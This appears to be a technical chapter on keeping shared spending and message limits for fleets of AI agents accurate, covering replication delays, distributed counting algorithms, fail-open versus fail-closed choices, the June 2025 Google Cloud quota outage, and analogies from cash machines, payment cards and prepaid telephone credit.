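A ledger with only one copy can lose its record if the machine fails. Redis Cluster keeps extra copies, but it normally confirms a change before the copies have it, as *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) explains. If the main machine then crashes, a copy that missed the change can take over, and the change is lost. If that copy is 50 milliseconds behind and the fleet makes 200 fifty-cent calls per second, about $5 of spending would be missing from the total. Guan accepts such losses for rate limits, but a system that enforces a strict budget has to wait until at least one other copy has the change before it allows the action.

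That wait is short if the second copy is in a nearby building. It is longer between continents, because light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip between points 10,000 kilometres apart takes at least 100 milliseconds. Suppose the ledger keeps copies in three regions and waits until two of them have each reservation. If a round trip to the closest other region takes 60 milliseconds, an agent 10,000 kilometres from the ledger waits at least 160 milliseconds. This adds about 3 percent to a five-second model call, and more than six seconds to a run of 39 actions.

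The ledger must save decisions in groups at these distances, because locking its total for 60 milliseconds per operation would limit it to about 16 operations per second. Grouping restores the capacity but leaves the 160-millisecond wait, which the company can remove from most actions by giving each continent a lease.

### When exact counting becomes expensive

The delay is more noticeable on short tool calls. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), tool calls ranged from quick file inspections to whole tasks handed to subagents. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the average call took 16.8 seconds, but 70 percent of the calls by Claude, Anthropic's model, took less than a second. Those short calls made up less than 1 percent of Claude's total tool time. If Claude's overall average was also about 16.8 seconds, its short calls averaged less than a quarter of a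 second, so a 20-millisecond check would add at least 8 percent to their duration and a 160-millisecond check at least two thirds. Many of these calls may not need a fleet-wide check, since reading a local file doesn't spend money or send a message.

Limits on database records can multiply the number of checks. If each of the 1,000 agents runs a query every five seconds and each query returns 1,000 rows, the fleet runs 200 queries and reads 200,000 rows per second. Checking each row separately would take 200,000 checks per second instead of 200. Airbnb counts rows without separate checks by measuring each request to its key-value store in units that reflect rows, bytes and response time. A ledger can likewise reserve 1,000 reads for a query at once, so the fleet needs only 200 checks per second.

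A limit on *distinct* records takes more work, because the ledger has to look up each identifier to check whether the fleet has already read that record, even if the agent sends all 1,000 identifiers in one message. The fleet would need 200,000 lookups per second, however few messages it sent. The ledger could divide the identifiers among several machines, but it would then have to total the counts across them or give each machine a share of the limit.

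Some model services are also busy enough to make exact counting difficult. Databricks built one with the software company Superhuman that handles 200,000 queries per second. A single budget for that service would need 200,000 reservations and as many settlements per second, which is close to the rate Mohammadi's ledger reached in memory without saving anything. The service would have to group its budget decisions or hand out leases.

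### The fewest messages needed to watch a total

A fleet that acts too often to report every action can report in blocks. Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi worked out how few messages this takes in *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (2008). In their model, *k* sites count events, and a coordinator must detect when the combined total reaches a limit. The sites could be agents, machines or regions. If *R* is the amount left before the limit, each round works as follows:

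1. The coordinator sets the block size to *R* / (2*k*).
2. A site sends a report each time it has used another full block.
3. After *k* reports, the coordinator collects the exact count from every site, calculates the new *R* and starts the next round.

The *k* reports account for half of *R*. No site can have a full unreported block, so the unreported usage is less than the other half. The total therefore can't pass the limit during a round, and every round uses up at least half of what was left.

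With 1,000 sites and a limit of 1,000,000 actions, the first block is 500 actions. After 1,000 reports, the fleet has taken at least 500,000 actions and at most 998,501, because 999 sites may each have taken 499 unreported actions. In the slowest case, each round uses exactly half of what remains, so the next blocks are 250 and 125. After nine rounds, at most 1,953 actions remain and the block is about one action, so the sites report each one.

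A round takes about 4,000 messages: 1,000 reports, 1,000 requests for exact counts, 1,000 replies and 1,000 announcements of the new block size. Nine rounds and the single reports at the end come to about 38,000 messages, compared with a million if the sites report every action. Cormode and colleagues also show that the coordinator can skip collecting the exact counts and halve the block each time. That leaves 2,000 messages per round, or about 20,000 in total.

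This agrees with the published bounds. *Continuous Distributed Monitoring* (Cormode, 2012) gives the number of messages as proportional to *k* log(*L*/*k*), where *L* is the limit. Here *k* log₂(*L*/*k*) is about 10,000, and the total is twice that because the coordinator also announces each round. The 2008 paper proves that any deterministic method needs a number of bits at least proportional to *k* log(1/(*εk*)), where *ε* is the fraction of the limit by which the alarm may come early. For an exact alarm *ε* is 1/*L*, so the bound is again *k* log(*L*/*k*), and no deterministic method can do much better. If the alarm may come at 99 percent of the limit, seven rounds and about 14,000 messages are enough. Cormode and colleagues also give a randomised method in which the number of messages doesn't depend on the number of sites, but it sometimes gives a wrong answer, so it suits alerts better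 than strict limits.

Waiting for *k* reports keeps the number of messages low. In a simpler version that Cormode describes, the coordinator collects every site's count as soon as one site has used 1/*k* of the remaining amount. If one busy site performs all the actions, the coordinator collects counts each time that site uses a thousandth of the remainder. Reaching the last 1,000 actions would take about 6,900 collections. Each collection needs about 3,000 messages for requests, replies and announcements, so the total is nearly 21 million, far more than if sites reported every action.

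Both versions are designed to raise an alarm, and their analysis leaves out message delays. If a site keeps working while its report is on the way, the fleet can pass the limit before the alarm arrives. A company can prevent this by treating the blocks as leases. In the first round, each site gets a lease of 500, and the coordinator keeps the other 500,000 to replace used-up leases. A site that has used up its lease must get a new one before it continues. When the coordinator shrinks a lease, the site must confirm the smaller amount before the coordinator gives the difference to another site. This is the shrinking lease described earlier, with a rule for how fast to shrink it. Sites have to request permission one action at a time for only about the last 2,000 of the million actions.

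The fleet of 1,000 agents would take about 83 minutes to perform a million actions. A strict ledger that exchanged four messages per action would handle 800 messages per second, a light load for a server. Reporting in blocks is much more useful at 200,000 reads per second or when a fleet is spread over several continents.

### Keeping the counter running

The machines for a few hundred checks per second cost little, but someone has to keep the count correct as the software around it changes. In *How we scaled the GitHub API with a sharded, replicated rate limiter in Redis* (2021), GitHub describes counters kept in Memcached, an in-memory cache shared with other parts of its software. When the cache filled up, it sometimes deleted counters that were still in use, which gave the affected clients a new allowance too early. If a fleet's daily budget were kept this way, the fleet could spend the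 full amount twice.

GitHub moved its counters to several Redis clusters and had its application choose a cluster for each counter. In each cluster, one main machine accepted writes and several copies handled reads. Some clients soon reported that GitHub had refused their requests while telling them they had 5,000 left. The refusal came from a copy that still held the previous period's count, and the 5,000 came from the main machine, which had already started the new period's count. GitHub fixed this by having the application check whether a period had ended. Clients could still exceed the limit because the limiter counted each request only after it finished. GitHub was considering counting each request at the start and subtracting those that should not count toward the limit, which is close to a reservation.

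GitLab gave its rate-limit counts their own Redis service, which kept other data from crowding them out. GitLab later replaced that service with one based on Redis Cluster, according to its *Redis-ratelimiting Service*. But in Pydantic's design, adding machines doesn't give a store more capacity, because each store's counters are kept together.

Upgrades can also make the count wrong. A recent version of Pydantic's budget tool changed the names under which it stores counters. Upgraded workers read both names and add the two totals, which takes an extra read for each counter, but workers on the old version read only the old name. Suppose a fleet with a 100-dollar limit has spent 60 dollars when the company starts upgrading workers one at a time. The upgraded workers spend another 30 dollars and record it under the new name. The old workers still read a total of 60 dollars and can spend 40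 more, which brings the true total to 130 dollars. If the company goes back to the old version, the 30 dollars are no longer counted.

Pydantic advises keeping the upgrade short and treating a return to the old version as a reset. It plans to stop reading the old names in version 0.28.0, so a company with long-lasting counters may have to move them by hand before then. For a strict limit, stopping all the old workers before starting any new ones is safer, though the fleet can't work during the changeover.

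## What to do when the count cannot be reached

Even a well-run ledger can become unreachable if its machine crashes or the network has a *partition*, in which parts of a system keep running but can't exchange messages. An enforcement point that loses contact with the ledger must still handle the next request. It can *fail open*, allowing actions that it can't check, or *fail closed*, refusing them.

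### The choice that a partition forces

Suppose regions A and B share a limit of 10,000 messages a day. They have sent 9,999, and both know it, when the link between them fails. Three things can happen next:

1. Only A gets a request to send a message. It fits within the limit, so A should allow it.
2. Only B gets a request, and B should allow it.
3. Both get a request, but only one of the two messages fits.

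A can't tell case 1 from case 3, and B can't tell case 2 from case 3. If A allows its message in case 1 and B allows its message in case 2, both also send one in case 3, and the total reaches 10,001. To prevent this, at least one region must refuse its message, and it will also refuse when the other region is idle and the message would have been within the limit.

This is an application of the CAP theorem, named for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. The computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed it as a conjecture in 2000. *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) proved it for a stored value that users can read and write. Consistency here means that the system answers as a single machine would if it handled requests one at a time. Availability means that every working machine eventually answers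 every request it receives. Partition tolerance means that both properties hold even if the network loses messages.

The proof divides the machines into two groups and assumes that the network loses every message between them. A user writes a new value in one group, and availability requires the write to finish. Another user then reads the value in the other group, which must also answer. But that group has received the same messages as if nobody had written anything, so it returns the old value, which is wrong.

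Under this definition a refusal counts as an answer, so a limiter that fails closed is still formally available. But the refusal is wrong if a machine with the full count would have allowed the action. A limiter that cannot reach the count must therefore either refuse some permitted actions or risk exceeding the limit.

Gilbert and Lynch also prove that giving the machines clocks doesn't remove the choice, but it can keep the count exact whenever the network works. If every message between machines either arrives within a known time or never arrives, a machine can wait that long before it falls back on old data. After a failure, the machines can bring their data up to date within a fixed time, but correcting the count doesn't undo messages the agents have already sent.

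### How leases soften the choice

Brewer writes in *CAP Twelve Years Later* that the popular version of the theorem, in which a system can have only two of the three properties, is misleading. Designers who plan for partitions can keep some of each. Leases are one way to do this, because they keep the total within the limit while letting each region use what it already holds. A region refuses a message that the limit would allow only when its own lease has run out and unused messages remain elsewhere.

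A region that cannot reach the count can continue until it has used all the messages in its lease or the lease expires. A region that sends 4 messages a minute and has 200 left could work for 50 minutes, but if its lease expires in ten minutes, it must stop then. If the failure comes just before a lease runs out, the region must stop almost immediately. It can avoid this by renewing its lease early, for example when it has used half the messages or half the time.

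The expiry time should therefore be longer than the outages the company wants its agents to work through. Some last for hours, such as the power failure at a British data centre that disrupted services for 6 hours and 8 minutes in October 2026 (Google Cloud, 2026). But a seven-hour lease also keeps a crashed region's unused allowance from other regions for up to seven hours, so a company may prefer long leases for small amounts.

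### Arguments for failing open and failing closed

Uber's limiter fails open. When the servers that calculate its drop ratios are unavailable, the programs on each host let traffic continue. Jiang and colleagues explain that refusing it would risk a self-inflicted outage. The limiter is meant to keep services running, and refusing all traffic would cut off healthy ones. Most of the time traffic is below the limit, so an exact count would have allowed the same requests. A separate throttling layer closer to each application also protects against overload.

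Pydantic's budget tool fails closed, meaning that it refuses a request if it can't read the counter. Pydantic calls this the safe direction. The tool is meant to stop runaway loops, and an agent in a loop keeps running when the database fails. Without the total, the tool can't enforce the limit, so allowing requests would leave agents with no limit until the database recovered.

A failure to *write* the cost is harder to handle, because the model has already answered and the provider has already charged for it. Pydantic's tool reports the error and lets it end the run. If it ignored the error, the recorded total would be too low from then on. Pydantic suggests that companies handle this error in their own code if they would rather keep the answer than the count.

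Failing open is riskier than it looks under average traffic, because heavy use can make the count unreachable. If 1,000 agents retry at the same moment and overload the ledger, their checks time out, and the limit stops applying during the burst it was meant to contain. An attacker who can block the connection to the ledger can also remove the limit. If the fleet fails closed, the same attacker can stop all its work, which is a serious problem for some companies but doesn't let the agents spend or send more than the limit allows.

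Failing closed can be expensive because a refusal may come in the middle of a run. If 1,000 runs have each spent 3 dollars when the ledger fails and all have to start again, the company pays for 3,000 dollars of work twice. Pydantic warns that repeating the original prompt after a budget refusal also repeats any side effects, such as an email that the agent has already sent. It recommends saving the partial conversation so that the run can resume from the refused request. The same precaution can let runs resume after a ledger outage without repeating finished work.

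### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

A failed quota check disrupted much of Google Cloud, which rents out computing services, on 12 June 2025. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduced in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a program called Service Control checks requests to Google's services before they go through. It handles authorisation, policy and quotas for all of those services, according to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025). Each region runs its own copy, with its own database of policies.

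On 29 May, Google added code for further quota checks. The code couldn't handle missing data, but the faulty part never ran during the region-by-region rollout because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. Google had also not put the code behind a feature flag, a setting that would have let engineers turn it on gradually.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the databases. Because Google manages quotas globally, the change reached every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again, and customers received errors.

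| Approximate time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers begin investigating |
| 10 minutes | They identify the cause |
| 25 minutes | A switch that turns off the faulty check is ready |
| 40 minutes | The switch is in place everywhere, and smaller regions start to recover |
| 1 hour | Google posts its first public notice |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control recovers fully in us-central1, a large region in Iowa |

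Recovery in us-central1 was slow because the restarting copies of Service Control all called the same database at once and overloaded it. They lacked random delays between retries. Engineers had to limit how many copies started at a time and send some traffic to other databases.

Other accounts give longer durations because they measure different things. TheNote's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* (2025) summarises an early notice that gave the incident's length as three hours. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) counts 7 hours and 27 minutes until Google marked it as resolved. Some products still had backlogs to clear after the main fault ended.

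Running a copy in every region didn't help, because all the copies had the same code and received the same bad data. Copies protect against a broken machine or a local power cut, but a fault they share stops them all. A company with a standby ledger faces the same risk if the standby runs the same program and copies the same records. Google has promised to spread global data in stages, with time to detect problems, and to keep new features in critical programs off by default.

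Service Control crashed while reading data it could still reach, so this wasn't a partition. A rule inside Service Control to allow requests when a quota is unavailable might never have run. For a fleet, the rule for failing open or closed should therefore be in the program that calls the ledger, and that program should limit how long it waits for a reply.

The outage also took down Google's status page, which delayed the first notice, and some customers lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud. If a fleet's ledger and alarms run in the same place, the agents may fail open without anybody knowing.

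Google ended the outage by manually bypassing the quota check, in effect making it fail open. It has promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. In its summary of the promised changes, Google doesn't say whether this includes authorisation. Skipping an authorisation check is more dangerous than skipping a quota check, because it could let a stranger read private files, whereas an unchecked quota may leave a server too busy for an hour. A company should likewise separate the check on what an agent *may* do from the check on how much the fleet has already done, so that it can skip the fleet check without also skipping the permission check.

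Google's quotas mainly protect the capacity of its services, so the outage is good evidence for failing open when the danger is overload, but much weaker evidence for doing so when the limit is on harmful actions. In a different outage, on 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that all Gemini models share, and customers received errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud. Google promised stricter validation of changes and better alerts. It did not list failing open as a remedy, although it doesn't say whether it considered letting requests bypass the filter.

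Many customers in that outage received error 429, the code for a rate limit, so an agent, or a person reading its logs, could easily have concluded that the fleet had used up its quota. A fleet's own ledger should return a separate message when the count cannot be reached, with an instruction to wait and not look for another account or supplier.

### Cash machines and payment cards

Banks have long had to decide what a cash machine should do when it can't reach an account. High Scalability's *Myth*, which reports a talk by Brewer, explains that cash machines switch to a separate mode when a network partition cuts them off from the bank. In this mode they favour availability, partly because a machine that pays out earns money. Brewer says they also limit net withdrawals, for example to 200 dollars. The bank reconciles the accounts afterwards, and may charge a fee for an overdraft or accept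 the loss.

Chip payment cards can store a similar limit. Under EMV, the standard that most such cards follow, a card can approve some purchases without contacting the bank. The chip can count consecutive offline purchases and add up their amounts. There is often a lower and an upper limit. Once the total passes the lower limit, the card has the shop's terminal try to contact the bank. If the terminal can't connect, the card can still approve purchases up to the upper limit, after which it declines them. The bank can reset the totals once the card is online again.

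Suppose the limits are 50 and 100 dollars, and a customer has spent 80 dollars offline. For a purchase of 15 dollars, the card tries to go online, but it can approve the purchase without a connection because the total would be 95 dollars. Without a connection, it would decline a purchase of 30 dollars because the total would be 110 dollars.

An offline limit differs from a lease because the bank doesn't necessarily set the money aside. If two cards draw on an account that holds 60 dollars and each can spend 100 offline, they can overdraw it by 140. The bank knows its largest possible loss in advance. A fleet could use the same rule by letting each disconnected region take a fixed number of unchecked actions. As with the cards, the allowance must not renew until the region has reported what it used. Otherwise a region whose connection fails ten times in a day would get ten allowances.

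### Failure settings for prepaid services

RFC 8506, the standard under which telephone companies grant units of prepaid credit, lets the company choose the behaviour for each service. It applies when the network equipment can't reach the server that holds the customer's balance. Bertz (2019), in *Diameter Credit-Control Application*, defines three settings for a continuing service such as a call:

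- **Terminate.** The equipment ends the service if no answer arrives before a timer expires. The recommended time is 10 seconds. This is the default.
- **Continue.** The equipment tries a backup server if it can, and otherwise goes on providing the service.
- **Retry and terminate.** The equipment tries a backup server if it can, and ends the service if that fails too.

"Retry and terminate" is less strict than it sounds. When the timer expires, the equipment should keep the service running, measure its use and wait for a late answer, for example until 120 seconds have passed. The customer can therefore receive almost two minutes of unapproved service before the retry. A telephone company can tolerate this, but an agent could send hundreds of messages in that time.

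A setting sent by the balance server overrides one stored in the equipment, so whoever manages the money can decide how much risk to take. A fleet's ledger could likewise attach to each lease a rule for what to do if contact is lost, so the agent has it in advance.

The standard also lets companies combine "continue" with a second setting that requires a separate accounting server to accept the usage records. The customer then keeps the service when the balance server is down, but only if the accounting server is still recording their usage. For a fleet, this means that an agent should stop if it can neither check the count nor save a record of its action.

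One-off charges have their own default. If the equipment knows that the server hasn't taken the money, it refuses the service. Otherwise, it provides the service, saves the charge to permanent storage and sends it again later, marked as a possible duplicate. Bertz warns that the account may be empty by then.

The server and the equipment also need compatible rules. When the server detects a failure during a session, it ends the session and returns the reserved units to the customer's account. If the equipment is set to continue, the customer can keep using the service while spending the returned credit elsewhere. A strict ledger must keep the units reserved until the disconnected agent's use of them is known.

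### Sorting actions by what can be undone

Whether a fleet should fail open depends mostly on the action. For each action, the table shows whether the company can undo going over the limit and what it loses by refusing the action.

| Action | Can the company undo an excess? | What does a refusal cost? | What to do without the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable spending, such as an order with free cancellation | Yes, if somebody checks in time | A missed purchase or an unfinished task | Continue up to a fixed amount, record each order and cancel the excess |
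| Irreversible transfers, such as payments to outside accounts | Only if the recipient agrees | Usually a late payment, sometimes a penalty | Pay only from a lease, and otherwise wait |
| Messages to outsiders | No | Usually a delay, but more for an urgent warning | Queue them, and send urgent ones from a lease |
| Reading sensitive records | No, since the agent has already read them | A delayed task, or real harm in an emergency | Refuse, but keep a small lease for emergencies that a person approves |

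"Refundable" has to mean that the other party will return the money, as OpenAI does when customers overspend their credits.

Model calls fall between the first two rows, because the company usually can't get the money back but a small overrun does limited damage. Suppose one outage in fifty happens near the limit and leads to 500 dollars of extra spending. Failing open then costs an average of 10 dollars per outage. If stopping the fleet for half an hour would lose 300 dollars of work, continuing is cheaper. The company still needs a cap on unchecked spending, because this calculation doesn't hold if a runaway fleet caused the outage.

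The harm from refusing an action depends on whether the action can wait. Guan cites a rule from engineers at the payment company Stripe that rate limiters suit requests which users can slow down without changing the outcome. A monthly newsletter can wait, but a fraud warning may be useless an hour later. The same kind of action can therefore need one rule for urgent cases and another for the rest. The company has to label the urgent cases before an outage, because an agent that applies the label during one can mark any message as urgent.

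One run often includes several kinds of action. A support agent might call a model to draft a reply, read a customer's record and then send an email. If the agent can't reach the email count, it can still write the draft and queue it to send later. Applying one rule to the whole run would either stop harmless work or let through an email that the company can't recall.

### A partition of thirty minutes

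Suppose five regions share a limit of 10,000 messages a day, and each normally sends 4 messages a minute. Regions D and E lose contact with the ledger and with each other for 30 minutes, while regions A, B and C can still reach the ledger.

The table compares four rules in three situations. In the first, the fleet has sent 4,000 messages when contact is lost, and demand is normal. In the second, it has sent 9,900. In the third, it has again sent 4,000, but an agent in region E is in a loop and tries to send 300 messages a minute. With leases, D and E each hold 200 unused messages in the first and third situations and 40 in the second. The leases don't expire during the partition. Under the rule in the last column, each disconnected region can send up to 150 messages that the ledger hasn't set aside.

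| Situation | Total if D and E fail open | Total if they fail closed | Total with leases | Total with 150 unchecked messages each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 sent, normal demand | 4,600 | 4,360 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 9,900 sent, normal demand | **10,240** | 10,000 | 10,000 | **10,240** |
| 4,000 sent, loop in region E | **13,480** | 4,360 | 4,680 | 4,630 |

On an ordinary morning, the fleet is far below its limit, so failing closed delays 240 messages for no benefit. The other three rules let them all go out.

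Near the limit, A, B and C use up whatever the ledger has left. If D and E fail open, they send another 240 messages and the fleet ends 240 over the limit. With leases, D and E can each send 40 messages in the first ten minutes and must then hold back the remaining 80, so the fleet ends at exactly 10,000.

The difference is largest in the case of the loop. If region E fails open, it sends 9,000 messages in half an hour, and the fleet exceeds its limit by 3,480. With a lease, it stops after 200 messages, or 40 seconds. The region's other agents then have to stop as well, unless a nested cap has kept the faulty agent from using the whole lease.

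Region E could do better than failing open by adding its own messages to the last total it received. It would then stop after 6,000 messages, when its running total reached 10,000, and the fleet would end only 480 over. In the worst case, though, if *k* regions are cut off while *R* messages remain, each of them uses the full *R*, and so do the regions that can still reach the ledger. The overshoot is then *kR*, or 12,000 messages in this example.

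The fixed allowance of 150 gives a smaller and more predictable maximum excess. With two regions cut off, the fleet can exceed its limit by at most 300 messages. If the ledger crashes, all five regions are cut off and the maximum excess is 750. A company that can't accept any excess could set the ledger's limit at 9,250 and reserve the other 750 for these failures. The allowances would then be leases, because the ledger would have set them aside in advance.

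When contact returns, D and E must report every message they sent during the partition, because any unreported message leaves the daily total too low for the rest of the day. If the 240 messages from the ordinary morning go unreported, the fleet can finish the day at 10,240 messages, even though it was far below its limit when the link failed. The ledger should therefore settle a region's saved records before issuing it new leases.

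If D and E failed closed, they instead have 240 messages waiting. Sending them all at once could overload the ledger again, as the restarting programs did to Google's database. Random delays spread the requests out. Agents should also check whether each message is still worth sending, because a customer who asked a question 30 minutes ago may have found the answer or written again since then.
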